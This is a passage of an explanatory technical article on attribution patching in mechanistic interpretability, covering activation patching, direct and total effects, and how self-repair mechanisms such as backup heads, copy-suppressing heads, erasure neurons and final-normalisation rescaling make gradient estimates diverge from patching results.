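# Attribution patching and the compensation it misses: gradient estimates of component effects under self-repair

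## Activation patching and the components of a transformer

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher replaces one part's output with the output it gave on a different input, recomputes everything after it, and records how much the final answer changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Patching measures each part's effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each part. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all parts at once from a single gradient, using a tiny fraction of the computation. The estimate can be badly wrong, and one reason is self-repair, in which later parts of a model often respond to a disturbance by changing their output in a way that offsets some of its effect.

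### The residual stream and what adds to it

A transformer language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can remove earlier content from the stream only by adding its negative.

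Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each position up to that one, and a softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in these proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work at one position at a time. They pass the vector through a wide row of simple nonlinear units, the neurons, and add the result. The heads of one layer run in parallel and independently, so if x is the stream entering an attention layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads, the stream leaving it is

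x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

With 12 such layers the model has 144 heads. By convention "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns logits into probabilities. If the normalisation were not there, each component's share of a logit would be one term in a sum and nobody would need anything cleverer to find it. The usual form, LayerNorm, is

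LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector and γ and β are learned constants. RMSNorm, a common variant, leaves out the subtraction of the mean. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, neighbouring layers can absorb every part of this except the division by σ. And σ depends on the whole stream. If taking out one head lowers σ from 10 to 8, the contribution of every other component to the logits grows by a quarter, although none of those components has changed.

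Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, recomputed the normalisation and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this with the usual shortcut, which keeps σ at its original value. Over 1,000 text sequences, the shortcut was off by 49% of the average size of the true change.

### Two prompts and one number

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. A sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the gradient method, uses this pair of prompts:

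- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The correct next word is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. The prompts differ by a single word. Both have the same grammar and the same two candidate names, and both call for a name next, so a component that responds only to these shared features has nearly the same output on each prompt, and swapping those outputs has almost no effect. Patching therefore finds the components that respond to the difference between the prompts, but misses other components that the task needs.

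The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a key word, as above, with adding random noise to that word's embedding. On IOI, the two methods identified different sets of heads. On factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. They recommend the swap because they found tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into internal states that ordinary text does not produce.

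Activation patching also needs a metric, a single number that measures the behaviour. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 sentences. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because words other than the two names receive a large share of the probability.

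Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability for two reasons. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so contributions roughly add up, whereas the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. It also ignores anything that boosts both names equally. Its weakness is that a patch that only disrupts a corrupted run lowers the logit of "John", which raises the logit difference as if the patch had helped restore "Mary".

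In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used the negative log probability of the correct token instead of the logit difference. They noted that the logit difference might make gradient estimates look better than they are, because it is linear in the logits. Results on the two metrics are not directly comparable.

### Patching a component

With the prompts and the metric fixed, the experiment runs as follows.

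1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation (the output) of every component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, and at the chosen component, say head 9.6 at the last token, replace the activation with the stored one.
4. Let all later layers recompute from the altered stream.
5. Record the metric again and subtract the value from step 2.
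6. Go back to step 3 with the next component.

In a formula, for a component n:

effect(n) = metric(clean run with n set to its corrupted value) − metric(clean run).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is −2. Some papers rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run is at 0 and the clean run is at 1. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5, the patched run is 5 units above it and the clean run is 7 units above it, so the rescaled value for the patched run is 5/7, or about 0.71.

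The component a researcher patches can be the whole residual stream at one position, an entire MLP layer, one head or one neuron. Kramár and colleagues treat each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component.

In step 4, later heads and MLP layers receive an altered input and react to it, so the metric reflects both their reaction and the loss of the component itself.

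### Noising and denoising

The procedure above puts corrupted values into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The reverse, denoising, puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring that component alone is enough to bring the behaviour back.

It is tempting to treat the two as mirror images, and they are not. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy model in which a component C produces the answer from the outputs of two others, A and B. Let C need both of them (an AND gate). Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring A in a corrupted run achieves nothing, since B is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. Now let C need just one of the two (an OR gate), and the outcome flips:

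| How C depends on A and B | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | A, B and C | C only |
| Needs either one | C only | A, B and C |

A head and its backup act like an OR gate, since either one is enough to produce the behavior. If the head is corrupted in a clean run, the backup compensates, so noising the head changes the metric little or not at all even though the head was producing the behavior. This measures the change in the metric correctly, but it may not be the right measure of the head's importance.

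In the original write-up, Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, as do Zhang and Nanda. Kramár and colleagues do the reverse, called noising, as do Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. The direction also determines where the gradient is computed, which is the corrupted run for Nanda and the clean run for the two noising papers.

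### From single components to a circuit

Researchers patch components one by one mostly to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition heads move this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from the repeated name. Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

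Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. That is a good score for so few heads, but it cannot prove that the circuit is complete, because a circuit containing only one of two parallel routes to the answer will also pass the test.

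Patching single heads would not have been enough to find this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads one at a time and kept those whose effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found only one of the three Name Movers this way, whichever way they corrupted the prompt. Wang and colleagues had relied on path patching, which sends the replaced activation only along chosen connections, and on a lot of manual inspection.

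### The cost, and the slope that replaces it

Each pass through steps 3 to 5 takes one full forward pass of the model and tests one component on one prompt pair. Zhang and colleagues count N interventions per prompt for N components, so the number of runs grows in proportion to both the number of components and the number of prompts. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position of a 14-token sentence takes 144 × 14, or about 2,000 runs, which is easily manageable.

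Patching every neuron individually is impractical in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. This matches the architecture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which gives the model 80 layers with four times 8,192 neurons each, multiplied by the 1,024 token positions. At one forward pass per second, patching each node once would take 85 years for a single prompt pair.

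Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times over activation patching for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. With billions of neurons, this shortcut seems unlikely to make activation patching as fast.

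The backward pass computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation at once. Each gradient is a local slope, which is the change in the metric per unit change in one activation when that change is tiny and the rest of the model responds to it. Multiplying the slope by the change a patch would make to the activation gives the estimated effect, so a slope of 0.5 and a change of 4 give an estimate of 2. The estimate is exact when the metric changes linearly between the activation's old and new values.

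The gradient estimate can differ from the activation patching result when the model has a backup component. Suppose a head contributes 5 to the metric in the clean run and 0 after patching. A backup head contributes nothing while the first head contributes more than 3, but brings the total up to 3 once the first head falls below that. Patching the first head removes 5 and the backup restores 3, so activation patching records −2. In the clean run, a small change to the first head doesn't activate the backup, so the slope is 1 and the gradient estimate is −5. The slope would reflect a later component that responded even to small changes, but it misses this backup entirely. GPT-2 small has heads that resemble this backup. Wang and colleagues found that they took over copying the name only after the regular Name Movers were knocked out, whereas the gradient is computed on a run without any knockout.

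## Direct effects, total effects and the compensation between them

In the example of the head and its backup, the patch removed a contribution of 5, but the metric fell by only 2. The 5 is the head's direct effect, which leaves out the backup's response, and the 2 is its total effect, which includes that response. Activation patching measures the total effect, and attribution patching estimates it.

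### Three effects of one patch

The formal definitions go back to Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a general paper on causal inference. A drug, for example, can act on an illness directly and also through a second medicine that patients take for the first drug's side effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definitions to a language model, where the cause is the output of one component and any later component can pass the effect on.

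Let z be the component's output in the original run and z′ the output that replaces it. Let L(z) be the outputs of all later components when this component's output is z. The metric F depends on both. Then

total effect = F(z′, L(z′)) − F(z, L(z))

direct effect = F(z′, L(z)) − F(z, L(z))

indirect effect = total effect − direct effect = F(z′, L(z′)) − F(z′, L(z))

We measure the total effect by letting the later components recompute from the altered stream, and the direct effect by keeping their outputs fixed at their values from the original run. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. In the example, the direct effect is −5 and the total effect is −2, so the indirect effect is +3.

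McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect slightly differently, changing the later components' outputs while leaving the component itself at z. The two definitions agree whenever contributions are additive. With the logit difference as the metric, only the final normalisation breaks additivity, so only that step can make the definitions differ.

### Measuring the direct effect

Activation patching already gives the total effect. For the direct effect there are two methods, and the cheaper one is direct logit attribution. Once σ, the divisor in the final normalisation, has a fixed value, the logits are a linear function of the summed component outputs. Each component's contribution to the logit difference is therefore its output multiplied by a fixed direction and divided by σ. The direct effect of a patch is the change in that contribution:

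direct effect = (z′ − z) · (w_Mary − w_John) / σ

Here w_Mary and w_John are the unembedding vectors of the two names, with the normalisation's learned constants absorbed into them, and σ comes from the clean run. Suppose σ is 10 and a Name Mover's output has a dot product of 20 with this direction on the clean prompt. The head then contributes 2 logits. On the corrupted prompt it copies the other name, and the dot product is −20. The direct effect of the patch is −4 logits, twice the loss from deleting the head, because the patched head contributes −2 logits, which favours the wrong name, instead of 0.

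Only a component at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token. Anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to reach the last one. The Duplicate Token heads of the IOI circuit work at the position of the repeated name, so their effect is entirely indirect. The split also varies with depth. In a 32-layer model, McGrath and colleagues found that removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. Near the end of the model, the total effect was almost entirely direct, since few later components could respond.

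The other method, path patching, measures the direct effect by intervention. The experimenter runs the clean prompt, sends the component's corrupted output only to the final stream, and holds every later head and MLP layer at its clean output. If σ also stays at its clean value, the result equals the direct logit attribution. Path patching can also isolate other paths. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) cut the direct path from head 10.7 of GPT-2 small to the logits, and separately cut its indirect paths through later components. Most of the head's effect on loss on ordinary web text went through the direct path.

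The size of the direct effect depends on whether σ is held fixed, which is a matter of convention. Most work on self-repair fixes σ, so any rescaling counts as a response by the rest of the model. If σ were allowed to change, the same rescaling would count as part of the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues measured a 49% error for the fixed-σ shortcut in GPT-2 small, which shows that the difference can be large.

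### Self-repair as the gap between the two

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a definition:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Suppose patching a head removes a direct contribution of 1.0 logit, but the output falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8 logits. This is also the formula for the indirect effect, but "repair" fits only when the indirect effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect. If the output had fallen by 1.5, the indirect effect would be −0.5. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components that relied on the head now do worse. If the output had risen by 0.1, the indirect effect would be 1.1, and the model would have overcorrected.

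The gap between the direct and total effects is a net figure, so it can hide repair. Patching a head may weaken some later components that depend on it and trigger compensation in others. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of −1.0, an effect of −0.5 through the components that depend on the head, and triggers compensation of +0.8. The total effect is −0.7, so the formula gives self-repair of 0.3, although the compensation was 0.8.

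### Evidence from one circuit to ordinary text

Nearly all measurements of self-repair come from ablation, which removes a component's contribution without using a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text. The amount of self-repair may differ when patching with a matched prompt, which can do more than remove a contribution, as with the Name Mover whose direct effect was −4.

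Wang and colleagues first observed this compensation in the backup heads of the IOI circuit. They suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation when they found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model trained without dropout.

Their test was factual recall, with 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every layer they compared two measures of importance: its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. The second measure was smaller in most layers and on most prompts, even though an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.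 For example, when they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The "Hydra effect" is this increase in one attention layer's contribution after another is ablated. Late MLP layers also changed, subtracting less from the top answer's logit than before.

They then ablated every layer on every prompt and compared the direct effect with the summed response of all later layers. The relationship was close to linear in the middle layers and tightest at layer 23, where the response accounted for 92% of the variance. In these middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the restoration was incomplete at every layer after layer 13.

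Removing an entire attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow set of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Because a typical head matters on few tokens, they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair.

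Self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied a great deal from token to token. For some heads, the repair was negligible on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, so the model did better without the head. In Pythia-410M, head 20.14 had substantial direct effects, but they did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the head was ablated. No fixed rule such as "later layers restore 70%" holds for individual heads and tokens, so multiplying a direct effect by a constant does not give the total effect.

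### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The least expected source of repair is the final LayerNorm, which contains no component that could take over anything. Rushing and Nanda derive its effect for a head with no later heads or MLP layers to respond to it. If σ is the divisor before the ablation and σ′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × direct effect.

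If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio σ/σ′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31, which means a 2% change in the divisor has repaired 0.19 of the 0.5 loss.

The divisor σ tends to fall because a useful head usually writes in a direction that the stream already contains, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. Replacing it with output from unrelated text doesn't restore the length, because that output doesn't point the same way. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, σ fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation.

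How much repair this explains is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda put it at around 30%. They measured the rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect, limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they advise reading the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere, though, they describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a share of a different total.

The size of the rescaling effect also depends on the metric, because rescaling multiplies the metric's value. A 2% increase adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. This probably explains why two later studies that used logit differences found less rescaling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured at most 0.21 logits of it in GPT-2 XL on IOI, even when they removed many heads at once. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute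 at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling.

### Erasure neurons

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B subtracted from the top answer, and subtracted less once an attention layer had stopped promoting it. Rushing and Nanda explain how this produces repair. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by removing 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. When the first component is ablated, the second has nothing to remove. The direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect is −0.3, so the model has "repaired" 0.7 even though no component has taken over the first one's role.

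They traced this behaviour to individual neurons. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token usually had a negative contribution before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The strongest neurons vary with the prompt, and in the Pythia-160M test no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layers studied also shifted a little, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the strongest neurons are only part of the response.

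### Copy-suppressing heads

Attention heads can do something similar. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit of the right answer in IOI, and found that it has the same function on general text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

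In IOI, the Name Movers promote the correct name, "Mary", which the model is about to copy. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. Without the Name Movers, these two heads suppress "Mary" less, and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and compared the direct contribution of every later head before and after. They defined each head's share of self-repair as its increase divided by the sum of all the changes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%.

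The suppressors also respond to each other. If 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, 11.10 suppresses that token less, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress it more. When McDougall and colleagues ablated only the indirect paths from 10.7, the loss rose about twice as much as when they left its connection to 11.10 intact.

### Backup heads

Much of the remaining repair in IOI came from the backup Name Movers, which had no large negative contribution to reduce. Unlike suppressing heads, which attend more to a name that the Name Movers are copying and lower its logit, backup heads attend less to such a name and raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When the Name Movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it.

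The signal that suppresses the backup heads does not seem to be the prediction itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the Name Movers' output that raises the logit of the correct name, most backup heads hardly changed their response. The rest of the output must contain the information these heads use, but nobody has fully decoded it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the Name Movers and their backups may simply perform the same function at different depths. In this account, an earlier component marks a task as open, the first capable head performs it and marks it as done, and later heads then don't repeat it. They tested the idea by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers read, and the backup heads began to copy the name. Some backup heads also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. However, they also list evidence against the idea as a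 general theory, such as that heads that attend to the previous token don't appear to have backups.

### How the repair divides up

Gupta and colleagues gave the first full accounting of these parts on one task, IOI, in models of several sizes. They removed the heads that copy the name and split the repair into three terms: the suppression that lapsed, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Lapsed suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51 and, by subtraction, rescaling about 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the ablation, so they had little more to release. The term for other components combines backup heads, erasure neurons and any component that got worse, so it does not reliably measure backup heads alone.

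Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. In Pythia-410M, the same authors left ten heads running but stored their weights at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Recovery depended strongly on model size. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55, ending slightly better than it began, while Pythia-12B recovered about 0.12. In the ordinary run, the small model's suppressing heads subtract 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 for the large model's. In the smaller models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then shrinks. Gupta and colleagues think suppression develops to trim this excess, though they have shown only that the two tend to grow together during training.

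It would be wrong to conclude that large models have lost their backups. In a second experiment, the authors froze selected responding heads at their clean outputs and measured how far the output fell without their help. All values are in logits, and a negative fall is a rise:

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Fall in output | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with suppressing heads frozen too |
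|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

At 12B, freezing the backup heads lowered the output by another 0.30 logits, although the net response of the remaining heads outside the suppressing group was only 0.07. Some of these heads may help while others get worse, so that their effects cancel in the sum, but the authors did not test this. With both groups frozen, the output of the two larger models in the table fell by more than the direct loss, so the rest of the model added to the damage.

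These figures don't contradict the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7B model, since that study removed whole attention layers, tested factual recall and read the logit of a single answer. Still, the gap between the two results is a good reason not to assume that a repair rate measured in one setting applies in another.

### Active responders and silent ones

For a gradient, the size of the repair matters less than how it begins. McGrath and colleagues have a toy model that makes this clear. A component outputs x, which in the intact model equals the input u. A later component adds f, and the output is y = x + f. There are two simple ways to make the total effect of removing x exactly zero:

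- Erasure: f = −x.
- Backup: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Suppose u is 3 and we set x to 0. With erasure, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the change and 0 + 0 = 0 after it. With the backup, the output is 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after. In both cases the direct effect is −3 and the total effect is 0, so comparing the two effects cannot distinguish the mechanisms.

A small change can distinguish them. Lower x from 3 to 2.9, and the eraser weakens at once from −3 to −2.9. The output doesn't move, the slope is zero, and the gradient estimate is 0, which is the correct total effect. A backup that starts only past a threshold, as in the earlier example, does not respond to so small a change, so the gradient estimate is −3, which is the direct effect. (In the original toy the backup jumps into action at the slightest departure from u, and at such a jump no gradient exists.)

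By this test, the mechanisms sort as follows.

| Responder | In the intact model | After the patch | Does a small change already move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation | Divides the whole stream by σ | σ usually falls and every contribution grows | Yes |
| Erasure neurons | Subtract from the answer | Subtract less | Generally yes |
| Copy-suppressing heads | Subtract from the answer | Subtract less | Generally yes |
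| Backup heads | Contribute little | Supply the answer | Disputed |

The qualifier "generally" is needed because an active responder can compensate only up to a limit. A head that subtracts 0.41 logits from the answer can restore only about that much, unless it starts to support the answer. A gradient taken while the head is fully active extrapolates this recovery at a constant rate, so it will overestimate the repair for a large enough patch. Softmax inside a single head can also offset a disturbance before any later component responds.

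Active responders may be much more common than the examples from IOI suggest. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers during ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. When they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size before passing it to the next, the opposition changed almost linearly with the scale.

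A gradient includes this kind of response. But the response concerns directions in the residual stream, and Patrawala and colleagues did not measure how much of it affects a metric such as the logit difference. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family used in most work on IOI, so GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how later models respond.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and dispute that backups are ever silent. They argue that an ablation tests only a single point, which is not enough to tell whether a component switched on or had been responding in proportion all along. Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false, and every statement has a partner with the opposite answer. They moved one or two key neurons in steps from their value on the original statement to their value on its partner, which is the full range of an ordinary activation patch. At each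 step they measured how much some later neurons and directions contributed to the model's answer.

They describe the result with a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Here λ runs from +1, the intact model, to −1, the full patch, and a and γ are constants for each later component. A negative γ means that the component compensates, because its contribution rises as the original signal fades. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ explained 65 to 91% of the variation at two values in between, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear relation, all with negative slopes.

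If this held generally, a gradient would capture most compensation, and silent backups would be a minor problem. But most of the evidence comes from one task, and the authors chose the later components because their weights promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsehood. Two intermediate points can confirm that a response is smooth but, as the authors acknowledge, can't rule out a gentle curve. Three of the ten IOI heads also did not follow the line.

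*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides contrary evidence from eight documented backup heads in the IOI circuit, which are almost impossible to pick out by their effects in the intact model. When researchers rank heads by the effect of ablating each one in that model, a backup head outranks a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they first remove the three Name Movers and rank heads by how much their effects have grown, the figure is 94%.

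The two findings are compatible because ranking heads by ablation measures the *level* of a head's contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues measure its *slope* as another component changes. A head can contribute nothing and still have a steep slope, for example if its contribution is at the point of changing from negative to positive. Another head can contribute nothing because its attention to the relevant name is so close to zero that a small change makes no difference. Both count as silent backups by the usual definition, but a gradient detects only the first head's response.

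## Attribution patching on components and on edges

Attribution patching replaces the model with a linear approximation, so the estimate can only contain what the gradient contains. Once the prompt is fixed, the metric is a function F of one component's activation, with every later layer recomputing. Activation patching evaluates F at two points, the clean activation a and the corrupted activation a′. Attribution patching takes the value and slope of F at a, and extends a straight line from there:

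F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Subtracting F(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of patching component n:

AtP(n) = (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

The first term the expansion leaves out grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts that part of the error to a quarter. The method should therefore work best for patches that make only small changes.

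An activation is a vector, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Here is the calculation for a head whose output has just three coordinates:

| Coordinate | Clean | Corrupted | Change | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The estimate is −1.9. The metric is most sensitive to the third coordinate, but that coordinate adds nothing because the head writes the same value on both prompts.

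The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every activation and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and store the gradient with respect to every activation. (Training uses the same kind of pass to get gradients with respect to the weights.)
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply by the gradient and add up.

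A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. Patching 1,200 heads at 100 positions in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 runs, and dividing that by four gives Nanda's figure of 30,000.

With several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate on each pair before averaging. Otherwise, the estimates for a head that helps on half of the pairs and hurts on the other half could average to zero. But taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the score no longer shows whether a component supports the answer or opposes it.

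Attribution patching estimates also depend on whether a neuron's activation is read before or after its nonlinearity, while activation patching results do not. Consider a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Its input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, so its output goes from 0 to 2. Patching the input has exactly the same effect on the metric as patching the output. But the neuron's slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate based on the input is zero, while the estimate based on the output is 2 times the metric's gradient with respect to the output. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

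### The gradient as a sum over paths

Suppose a component writes a single number x into the residual stream. Layer G reads x and adds g(x). Layer H then reads the new total and adds its own response, h. The output is

y = x + g(x) + h(x + g(x)).

Let both layers partly offset a disturbance. When its input rises by 1, G's output falls by 0.3 and H's output falls by 0.2. The slope of y with respect to x is then

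(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.56.

Each of the four terms belongs to one path from the component to the output. If the patch changes x by −4, they contribute as follows:

| Path | Slope | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 1 | −4.00 |
| Through G only | −0.3 | +1.20 |
| Through H only | −0.2 | +0.80 |
| Through G, then H | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| All paths | 0.56 | −2.24 |

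Kramár and colleagues state the general rule. The gradient at a component is a sum over every subset s of the later layers:

∂F/∂n = Σₛ ∂Fₛ/∂n

Here ∂Fₛ/∂n is the gradient along the path that passes through the layers in s and skips the others via the residual stream. The empty subset is the direct path. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 23 attention and MLP layers after it, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, subsets. The backward pass avoids listing them by multiplying one factor per layer, as in 0.7 × 0.8 above, except that in a real model the factors are matrices.

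Attribution patching therefore estimates the total effect, not the direct effect, because it adds a linearised version of every indirect path to the direct one. If G and H respond linearly over the whole range of the patch, −2.24 is exactly the total effect and includes all 1.76 of the compensation. If G's response is nonlinear, the two terms that pass through G are wrong, but the other two may still be right. If G is a backup with zero slope at the clean point, the terms through G are zero and the estimate moves towards the direct effect.

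The Duplicate Token heads of the IOI circuit, for example, have no direct effect, so any score that attribution patching gives them comes entirely from indirect paths. Kramár and colleagues also note that finding direct effects doesn't require a gradient approximation, because calculating them exactly for every component already takes little compute.

The backward pass also goes through the final normalisation, so the estimate includes a linear approximation of the rescaling that a patch causes, unless the researcher holds the divisor σ fixed.

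Linearity allows some scores to be added. Nanda points out that the scores of all heads in one attention layer sum to the layer's score, and the scores of one head at each position sum to its score over the whole prompt. Scores from different layers can't be added this way. An early head's score already includes its influence through later heads, so adding the later heads' scores would count that influence twice.

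### Scoring the connections

A model has far more connections than components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Each one links the embedding, an attention head or an MLP layer to a later reader of the residual stream. Each head counts as three readers, one each for its query, key and value inputs, and the final output counts as one more.

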